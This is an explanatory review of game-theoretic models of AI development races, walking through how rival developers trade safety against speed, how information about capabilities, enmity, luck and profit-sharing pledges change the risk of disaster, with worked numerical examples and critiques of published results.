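# Game-theoretic models of AI development races: who builds first and whether safety work is shared

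## The parts of an AI race model

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which rival developers (research teams, companies or states) trade safety against speed, each hoping to be the first to build a powerful AI system. Researchers use these games to work out who builds it first, how much danger the competition adds, and whether a remedy such as merging two rivals or publishing a safety method would lower or raise that danger. The games are deliberately simple, and most of their numbers are assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which contains one of the more detailed models, presents its figures as a scenario, not as estimates of any laboratory's capabilities or of the real risk.

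AI race models follow an older form, the patent race, in which firms compete to invent something first. Economists began to model patent races around 1980. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces that work back to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who related market structure to the speed of research. It follows the work through to Harris and Vickers, whose firms watch each other's progress and may leapfrog a rival or become discouraged and give up. Fudenberg and Koh's own model adds a danger that research creates for both firms, so a firm can ruin everybody by racing, which it could not do in the earlier models.

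*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later modellers treat as the founding paper, drew on writing about the dangers of advanced AI and of certain kinds of knowledge. None of its seven references is about patents. Economists later combined this work with patent-race research. One of them, Fudenberg, had co-written one of the patent-race papers in 1983.

### Players, capability and the price of safety

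A race needs at least two players. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of teams, and Gan's main case has three laboratories. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses two states because so few places have the necessary computing power and talent.

Each player has a capability, which is either its skill at building AI or how far its AI has progressed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team's capability is a random number that the team cannot change. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability is the total of those speeds so far. The player with the higher capability at a given moment is the leader, and the one behind it is the laggard.

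The safety-performance tradeoff makes the race dangerous, because effort or time that goes into safety does not go into getting ahead. Modellers represent this tradeoff differently. Armstrong and colleagues define a team's score as its capability minus its safety level. In Gan's model, chips that run capability research cannot run safety research or serve customers at the same time. In *To regulate or not*, by Han and colleagues (2019), following safety procedures lowers a developer's payoff, while ignoring them avoids that loss and lets the developer move faster.

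The cautious option also differs from game to game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Both programmes aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In Roussel and colleagues' game, the cautious state halts development for a time, and a state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A result that "caution is stable" therefore means that countries keep to the baseline programme in the RAND game, but that states pause development in Roussel and colleagues' game.

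### Winning, and what "first" means

Under the simplest rule, the player with the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Other modellers use a contest function, a formula that turns the players' speeds or efforts into chances of winning. In Gan's version, each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a given rival by e^κ, where e is about 2.718 and κ (kappa) measures how much early arrival counts. If κ is 0.075, a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third if all three are level. At κ = 0 a head start has no effect and the winner is random, and as κ grows the earliest laboratory becomes almost certain to win.

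The prize is what the winner gains over the losers. Abraham and colleagues give both countries a positive payoff, since a country that comes second can still adopt the technology, and the first-mover advantage is the difference between the two payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues measure the prize by how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e, where e now stands for enmity and runs from 0 to 1. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. Firms earn profits continuously, and a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

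"First" can refer to deciding, finishing or deploying, and readers easily confuse the three. Deciding first means committing to a plan while the others can still react. In many race models nobody does this. Abraham and colleagues, for example, have both countries choose at the same time, and they use "first" to mean developing AGI first. Finishing first means reaching the capability before anyone else, possibly in secret. Deploying first means putting the system to use before anyone else. That decision is central to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models preemption, or acting early because a rival might act first. Fudenberg and Koh separate finishing from deploying in an extension of their model, where a new capability stays hidden for a fixed time and yields neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys it. Finishing first also doesn't guarantee winning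 the commercial prize. In Gan's model, a contest function gives the chance of winning it, and a later arrival sometimes does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, distinguish the claim that racing serves a country's own interest from the moral claim that the world would be much better off if that country won. Race models almost entirely concern self-interest. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, so high enmity is not evidence that the rival would do worse things with the technology.

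### When disaster strikes, and whom it hurts

Some models use a single random draw after the race ends to decide whether a disaster happens. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. Models that run over time instead use a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives given that it has not yet happened. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which by Gan's formula gives a probability of about 11 percent (1 − e^−0.12). The probability is slightly less than 12 percent because a disaster can happen only once.

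A race model must specify what causes its hazards. Gan includes one hazard for each month that an AI model of a given capability is in use and another for each step up to a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes only the second. In Fudenberg and Koh, the hazard depends on how far the most advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold. The threshold represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness and rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while capability stays at or below it, so firms can avoid the hazard entirely by pacing, which means developing no faster than safety advances.

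In most of these models, a disaster hurts everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out this assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' game, where a disaster leaves all players with zero. Han and colleagues instead assume that only a developer that skipped the safety procedures can suffer the setback, and that it loses only what it had accumulated. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the disaster harms everyone, and the harm can exceed the value of a safe victory. They argue that a model without this possibility would treat losing control of an AI as no worse than subordination to a victorious rival.

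When a disaster would harm every developer, each one ignores the part of the risk it creates that falls on the others. Gan calls this the hazard externality. As an illustration, suppose that three laboratories each have 100 at stake and that one of them can speed up by adding one percentage point to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is 3 in all, but only 1 of it falls on the laboratory that speeds up, so it will go faster for any gain above 1. In Gan's model, the same arithmetic affects how much risk a delay must remove before laboratories accept it. If the only reason to hurry is that later income is worth less, laboratories under a common rule accept another month's wait when it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of accumulated hazard, while three laboratories that decide separately require at least 0.75.

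So the externality would remain even if nobody cared about beating a rival. It disappears when the harm is private, as in Han and colleagues' game, because the careless developer then bears all of it. Gan's common rule is a narrow standard, since it counts the laboratories' stakes but not everyone else's losses. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster only ends the firms' profits. They remark that firms would find restraint easier if they gave weight to wider social losses.

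### What rivals can share

Rivals can share safety work, capability findings or information about their progress, and each affects a different part of the model. Safety work means research, tools and methods that lower the chance of disaster at a given capability, so sharing it affects the disaster rule. Developers may respond with risk compensation, taking more risk elsewhere because the improvement has made disaster less likely. Sharing a capability finding moves the laggard closer to the leader and changes who is likely to win. Sharing information about progress, such as how far along a laboratory is, changes what the players believe about one another but may not change their capability or safety.

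Gan distinguishes between the effects of publishing capability findings and publishing safety findings, and treats monitoring how much computing power a laboratory spends on safety as a third case, since it makes no finding public. Armstrong and colleagues recommend "sharing technologies or discoveries" to reduce enmity between teams, but they don't specify which discoveries, and their equations contain no term for a discovery that passes from one team to another. In practice, a paper on a new safety test can easily also reveal how capable the tested model is, and perhaps how its developer built it.

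### Equilibrium, and how one number changes the game

Modellers use these parts to predict what the players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend will be at the shop they like less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rival teams might reach an equilibrium by each reducing safety slightly in response to the others' cuts, until no team would gain by cutting further. An equilibrium can be bad for all the players, and when there are several, the definition doesn't determine which one they will reach.

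In a two-player example with invented numbers, the prize is worth 1, the loser gets 0, and both teams get 0 after a disaster. Two careful teams each win half the time, and the winner's system works safely with probability 0.9, so each has an expected payoff of 0.45. A careless team always beats a careful one, but its system works safely only with probability q. Two careless teams also each win half the time.

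| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | At q = 0.6 | At q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.9 / 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Careless | Careful | q | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Careful | Careless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless | Careless | q / 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

At q = 0.6, a team does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, a careless team gets 0.60 and a careful one gets 0.45. If the rival is careless, a careless team gets 0.30 and a careful one gets 0. Both teams therefore end up careless with 0.30 each, although each would have got 0.45 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual carelessness is its only equilibrium.

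At q = 0.4, a team does better to be careful if its rival is careful, with a payoff of 0.45 rather than 0.40, but it still does better to be careless if its rival is careless. This is a stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma, and it has two equilibria, one in which both teams are careful and one in which both are careless. With these payoffs, care is the better choice only if a team believes its rival is more than 80 percent likely to be careful. The players, the prize and the rule for winning are the same as before. Only q has changed, and the game becomes a stag hunt when q crosses 0.45.

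Changing other parts of the model, such as the contest function, can also produce a stag hunt. If q is 0.6 again but a careless team beats a careful one only seven times in ten, a team facing a careful rival earns 0.42 by being careless and 0.45 by being careful. Against a careless rival, it earns 0.27 by being careful and 0.30 by being careless.

Much of the disagreement over whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is about which payoffs to put in such a table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a matrix in which a country that races alone gets 4 and two countries that hold back get 3 each. They doubt that winning would bring complete domination, so they lower the 4 to 3, and a country then does no better by racing if the other holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the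 other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in nine. The conclusion that imperfect verification would be good enough depends on the payoff of 10, and a reader who thinks a race is less dangerous will want more assurance that the other side will hold back.

A forum post of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, expresses the crossover as a chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once that chance passes 50 percent. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. These thresholds are not comparable with the one in the example above, because restraint in the post means not building at all, whereas the careful teams in the example still race.

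Verbal descriptions rarely settle which game is being played. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match entries from a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The 604 entries that involved real strategic interaction fitted three games each on average, though the instructions were deliberately inclusive. The game also depends on the time span over which payoffs are added up. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each in a single round, while two safe ones earn 1 each. Unsafe play is then better for both, a structure known as Deadlock, so there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe developers expect 59 each. Two unsafe ones expect 68 each multiplied by the chance that accumulated risk does not wipe them out. If the chance of being wiped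 out exceeds about 13 percent, the unsafe pair does worse than the safe pair, and the dilemma appears.

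## A race in which only the winner's safety counts

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can choose any level of precaution from none to complete, whereas the teams in the example above could only be careful or careless. The model predicts how far competition lowers that level. Armstrong and colleagues solve the game three times, changing only what the teams know about one another's capabilities, and the danger differs each time. Their report came out in October 2013, and *AI & Society* published a version in 2016.

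### The rules of the game

In the full model, each of n teams draws a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability equal to its own s and otherwise causes a disaster. As before, a team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds and 0 after a disaster, where e is the level of enmity, the same for every team.

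The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If µ is 0.5, the most capable team possible scores −0.5 if it takes every precaution, so the weakest team can beat it by taking none. If µ is 10, precautions rarely change the ranking.

Even a team that cares only about itself wants some safety, because it gets nothing if its system fails. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes this point about the book's version of the race. If precautions had only drawbacks, no team would take any, even without rivals. In the 2013 model, a team lowers its safety only as long as it gains more from the better chance of winning than it loses from the added danger.

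### Nobody knows any capability

When no team knows even its own capability, all the teams are in the same position. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every team chooses the same safety level s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. With more rivals, a given team is less likely to be in second place, but the team in second place is closer to the leader, and the two effects cancel out.

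Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/µ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and its system is now more likely to fail by ε. The gain equals the cost when

s = µ/(en),

and the teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose full safety, while five teams choose 0.4, which means a 60 percent risk of disaster.

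Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to a situation in which teams do not know their own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

### Each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can choose its level of safety accordingly. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always gets a higher score, because a team would discard any extra capability that made it less likely to win. A team therefore wins when all its rivals are less capable, which happens with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

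If the team cuts its safety by ε, it overtakes any rivals that are only slightly more capable. Those rivals are also slightly safer, so the scores are closer together than the capabilities, and the cut gets the team past more of them than it otherwise would. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected cost leaves

e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′),

where s′ is the amount by which safety rises for each extra unit of capability. The solution is a straight line, s = x/k, with k = 1 + e(n − 1). Safety reaches 1 when capability reaches k and stays there.

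With one rival and e = 1, k is 2, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25. A team takes every precaution only if its capability is at least 2. Weak teams take the biggest risks because skipping precautions endangers them only if they win, which they seldom do. The winner is therefore most dangerous when it is weak, which happens only when every other team is even weaker.

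### Everyone knows every capability

With public information, the important number is the lead, meaning the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose that the leader has safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must make up the whole lead by cutting its own precautions, so its safety must be just below s minus the lead. That is also its expected payoff if it overtakes. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays only if

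s − lead > (1 − e)s, which means s > lead/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of lead/e, or full safety if the lead is at least e. This is the highest level at which the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. Teams further back would have to give up even more safety to win, so they don't affect the result.

For example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and it would prefer that to the payoff of 0.4 it expects from losing. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would expect a payoff of 0.3 whether it won or lost, so it would gain nothing by overtaking the leader.

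The 2013 report does not give the runner-up's safety level, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it for two states as a limiting case of a more general model. The runner-up's level is (1 − e) times the leader's, or 0.3 in this example, so the two scores are equal. The leader still wins, but it would lose if it became any safer.

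### The three cases compared

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk of disaster by averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table gives their results, again with k = 1 + e(n − 1).

| What teams know | Risk when µ is low | Risk when µ is high |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Their own only | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k), for µ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
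| Everyone's | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), for µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

Armstrong and colleagues graph these formulas. For particular values of n, µ and e, the formulas give the following risks of disaster, in percent.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own only | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
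| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 78 | 67 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 9.7 |

The most capable team wins in all three cases, as it would if every team took every precaution. No team moves ahead by cutting safety, because the others cut theirs too. So in this model, competition doesn't change who builds AI first; it only makes the winner's system more dangerous.

According to the abstract of the 2013 report, the danger surprisingly increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Having no information is always safest when there is any risk at all, but private information is not always safer than public information. With two teams and µ = e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67 percent when information is public and 78 percent when it is private. Under private information, even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.33, because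 it can't tell that it is ahead. Under public information, the leader chooses 0.33 on average, and more when it has a long lead.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception in the body of the report, where they say that public information can be safer when µ and enmity are both low. The values don't have to be extreme, since with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.7. The abstract of the journal version still states the general claim, although Armstrong and colleagues add that the lessons depend on whether the results persist "in more realistic models and analysis".

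At high µ, such as µ = 10, private information is much safer than public information. Under private information, a race is dangerous only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, the runner-up only has to be close behind the leader, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ.

### Why more teams can lower the risk

Adding teams usually makes this race more dangerous. Under public information, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so adding teams shortens the lead and reduces precautions. With no information, adding teams lowers each team's chance of winning, so each loses less by making its own system dangerous.

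Under private information, adding teams makes each team more likely to take risks, but it also tends to make the winner more capable. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and µ is 6. A team takes every precaution if its capability is at least 1.5 in a two-team race, or at least 3 in a five-team race. The winner takes risks only if every team is below the threshold, which happens about 6 percent of the time with two teams and about 3 percent with five. Even when the winner does take risks, it is usually closer to full safety in the larger race. The overall risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

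At lower values of µ, the first effect is stronger. With µ = 2 and the same enmity, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent. The two curves cross at a µ of about 3.8.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, not splitting them up. They note that splitting would help only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities. In their equations, however, a merger only removes a competitor. The merged team draws its capability from the same range as before, although a real merger would combine staff and computing power and might produce a leader with a long lead. In other models, the danger also depends on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical number of firms above which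 firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

### What enmity measures

Armstrong and colleagues rescale each team's preferences to run from 0 to 1, so a team's "enmity" is its loss from being beaten divided by its loss from a disaster, with both losses measured from the team's own success. If a firm values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 40 and a disaster at −100, its enmity is 60/200, or 0.3. If it later values a disaster at −500, its enmity falls to 0.1, although it dislikes its rival as much as before. Persuading developers that a disaster would be worse than they think therefore has the same effect as making them friendlier to their rivals.

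A catastrophe is already worse than geopolitical defeat in the 2013 model whenever enmity is below 1, though Roussel and colleagues present this possibility as an advance of their own model. They report two outcomes that the 2013 model does not produce. In the first, each state will pause only if it expects the other to pause. In the second, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. They attribute both outcomes to the new payoffs and to replacing a continuous choice of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. Rescaling can absorb the new payoffs, so the all-or-nothing choice and the element of luck they add to the contest are probably more important.

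Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case where the risk isn't already zero. With five teams and µ = 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, but only from 67 to about 45 percent if teams know their own capability, whether or not they also know their rivals'. Under private information, where each team knows only its own capability, some risk remains even as enmity approaches zero. With two teams and µ = 2, it levels off at about 8 percent. A capable team that hardly minds losing still gives up some safety to stay ahead of weaker teams, because they would take fewer precautions if they won.

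### A pledge to share the winner's profits

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers would promise to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The original aim was fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the clause to the 2013 model, mainly in its public-information form, and finds that the promise can also make the race safer.

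In the extended model, the winner gives away a share τ (tau) of its prize. The firms may not like where the money goes, so they have a "donation enmity", d. At d = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The donated share is worth the same to the winner and the losers, so the firms are competing only for the rest. Enmity falls from e to an effective level of

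e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a pledge, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If the firms pledge half the prize and donation enmity is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, even though it gives half the prize away, and the runner-up's rises from 0.20 to 0.47. Both gain because a disaster is much less likely.

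Each firm would still prefer to stay out while its rivals signed, so the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins. If two firms with µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5 decide before they know their capabilities, both gain from pledging the entire prize as long as donation enmity is below about 0.4. For five firms the limit is about 0.67, which is higher than their enmity towards each other. To avoid such a dangerous race, they would even let the prize go to causes they like less than a rival's victory.

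Whether firms would keep the promise is more doubtful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that they would have no incentive to leave once they learned each other's capabilities, but the equations support this only for close races. A leader that is ahead by at least e would take every precaution anyway, so the clause only costs it money. In the example with two firms, µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader is that far ahead 56 percent of the time. If the firms had pledged everything and donation enmity were 0.4, then 72 percent of the time the leader would prefer to have no clause. The paper also notes that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

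The safety benefit also depends on what firms know. If each firm knows only its own capabilities, a 99 percent pledge would still leave a risk of about 8 percent in the same example, because that risk remains even when enmity is almost zero.

### Testing the assumptions

Under public information with an enmity of 1, the runner-up takes no precautions. This doesn't raise the risk of disaster in the model, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's system can cause one. They explain in a footnote that a careless team that built a disastrous AI first would, by definition, have won the race. The assumption may be reasonable if only the first complete system is dangerous, but it leaves out accidents during testing and harm from a weaker system that a losing team releases. In a summary of their own work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call this assumption unrealistic, along with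 the assumption that the more capable team will certainly win. They find that when luck matters more, public information can be safer than private information even between bitter rivals.

Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so Fudenberg and Koh class the model as a static game, in which developers make "once-and-for-all decisions". Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams cutting safety step by step until they reach an equilibrium, but their equations give only the equilibrium. No team in the model can respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of its own, or add precautions late in the race if its system turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

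The score formula implies that precautions always slow a team down. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts this because customers may reward safer companies, and because safety and capability may improve together if AI systems have to work closely with people. Such precautions would raise a team's score, so no team would have a reason to cut them. The formula also implies that any team can make its system completely safe by giving up one unit of score. A team that is far enough ahead can therefore remove all the danger. If nobody yet knows how to make a powerful system safe, a long lead provides time to work on the problem but doesn't guarantee a solution.

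The model has no variable for shared safety work, and the simplest way to add it would be to make precautions lower a team's score by less. Suppose a published method halved this reduction for everyone, so that a team's score became its capability minus half its safety. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged and turns this into the original game with µ twice as large. For two teams with an enmity of 1, raising µ from 2 to 4 lowers the risk from 33 to 8 percent under private information and from 42 to 23 percent under public information. This case favours sharing because every team can use the method equally well and the method reveals nothing about its inventor's capability. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider it. They thought people could do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, except steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little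 advantage.

"Racing to the Precipice" recommends sharing discoveries only as a way to reduce enmity. But sharing can also show rivals how capable a team is, which in this model may raise the risk. Suppose two teams start with private information, µ = 2 and an enmity of 1. The risk is then 33 percent. If sharing made all capabilities public and left enmity unchanged, the risk would rise to 42 percent. Enmity would have to fall below about 0.76 for sharing to make the race safer.

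## What rivals know, and whose mistakes can cause disaster

Emery-Xu and colleagues rebuild the 2013 model without the two assumptions they call unrealistic: that the more capable team always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. They conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than secrecy, and that a race becomes more dangerous when losers can cause disasters too. Their equations support the second conclusion better than the first.

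### Adding luck to the race

Two states compete to build a dangerous technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Capabilities, safety levels and payoffs follow the 2013 model, and a state's performance is its capability minus its safety. With e again standing for enmity, a state's expected payoff is

own safety × chance of winning + (1 − e) × rival's safety × chance of losing.

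The new part is a contest function. A state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead)),

where exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. Emery-Xu and colleagues call m the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows the rule approaches the one in the 2013 model. At m = 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. If two states are equally capable and one takes every precaution while the other takes none, the careless one wins 99.8 percent of the time, so luck is still a small factor at m = 6.

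Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works, and high when they are improving a known technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the work had become secret. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the same research, applies the idea to AI. Decisiveness is high if developers can reach transformative AI by adding computing power to known algorithms, and low if they still need to discover a new one. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to quantify.

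### How a known lead changes each side's precautions

Suppose that two equally capable states know that they are level. Each wins half the time, so cutting safety by a tiny amount ε costs a state ε/2 in failed victories. The cut raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and winning is worth es more than losing, where s is the safety level they share. The gain equals the cost when

s = 2/(me),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the states choose 0.56 at m = 4 and 0.22 at m = 10. Without luck, they would choose 0.

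The equations in the 2022 draft also give the safety levels when one state is ahead. The table uses an enmity of 0.9 and compares m = 4 with a race without luck.

| Lead in capability | Leader's safety, m = 4 | Laggard's safety, m = 4 | Risk, m = 4 | Leader's safety, no luck | Laggard's safety, no luck | Risk, no luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 44% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |
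| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 28% | 0.67 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0% |

A state that learns its rival is close cuts safety, because a small cut then has the largest effect on who wins. When luck also affects the outcome (m = 4), this incentive is weaker and close races are much less dangerous. But luck makes races with a long lead more dangerous, because a trailing state that neglects safety sometimes wins.

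A state that learns it is far behind might give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Bimpikis and colleagues on contests, in which such a competitor may concede the prize. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a similar result for states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up.

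In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, however, nobody can leave the race. At m = 4, the laggard takes fewer precautions as it falls further behind, because they matter to it only if it wins. The risk still falls, because the leader becomes more careful and wins more often. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players who fell behind acted less safely, which also gives a reason to doubt that laggards will give up. But that finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the players' unsafe choices endangered only themselves.

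A state that overestimates its rival puts too much into speed. In the table, a leader that is 0.6 ahead but believes its lead is only 0.3 would choose a safety level of 0.68 instead of 0.85 at m = 4. Without luck, it would choose 0.33 instead of 0.67. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew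 it was ahead. The number of missiles is also weak evidence of how carefully either country built them.

### Comparing public and private information

Public information can make a state more or less careful. Suppose luck plays no role, enmity is 0.9 and a state has a capability of 1.2. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.63. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 0.2, it takes every precaution. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.1, it cuts its safety level to 0.11. Whether disclosure lowers the overall risk depends on how often each situation arises and how strongly the states react.

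Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the overall risks at µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Their formulas, together with expected safety levels from the 2022 draft, give the following risks of disaster. (The draft labels those levels with an enmity of 0.2, but they match its formulas only at 0.9.)

| Decisiveness | No capabilities known | Own only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| m = 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
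| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Having no information is safest throughout, but Emery-Xu and colleagues think that real states usually know something about their own capabilities. They report that public information is safer than private information below about m = 6, where luck matters more, and more dangerous above it. They argue that as luck becomes more important, states that know they are closely matched quickly restore their precautions, because cutting safety no longer brings a reliable advantage. States with private information react more slowly because each still fears that it may be behind. In their account, public information therefore remains dangerous when rivals are hostile, closely matched and confident that a small advantage will decide the race.

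This reversal depends on the draft's formula for private information, which does not solve the contest the draft describes. In the proof, a rival adjusts its safety after luck changes its capability, as if it knew its luck before choosing, but under the stated winning rule, luck comes after both choices.

At m = 4, a state with an average capability of 0.72 chooses a safety level of 0.53 under the formula. If it raises that level by ε while its rival follows the formula, it gains about 0.52ε because its victories are safer and loses about 0.39ε because it wins less often. It would therefore choose more safety, so the formula does not give an equilibrium.

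A rough numerical solution of the contest as stated gives a private-information risk of about 23 percent at m = 4 and 40 percent at m = 7, both lower than the corresponding risks under public information. In this example, luck makes races safer but does not make public information safer than private information. The published result needs an independent check before anyone bases a disclosure policy on it.

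The article also gives a threshold that µ must exceed for public information to be more dangerous when there is no luck. This threshold is ((1 + e)³ + e²)/(3e), or about 2.4 when enmity (e) is 0.5. But the strategies that Emery-Xu and colleagues give for this case imply a threshold of about 1.7, the same as in the 2013 model.

### When a loser can cause the disaster

An accident can happen before anyone wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that started at a Soviet biological weapons laboratory.

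To include such accidents, they replace the winner's safety level with a weighted average,

γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety,

where γ (gamma) runs from 0.5 to 1. At γ = 1 only the winner matters, and at γ = 0.5 both states matter equally.

The loser is usually the less careful state, so the risk rises when its mistakes can also cause disaster, even if no state changes its behaviour. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 and the runner-up chose 0.3. If both levels count equally, overall safety is 0.45.

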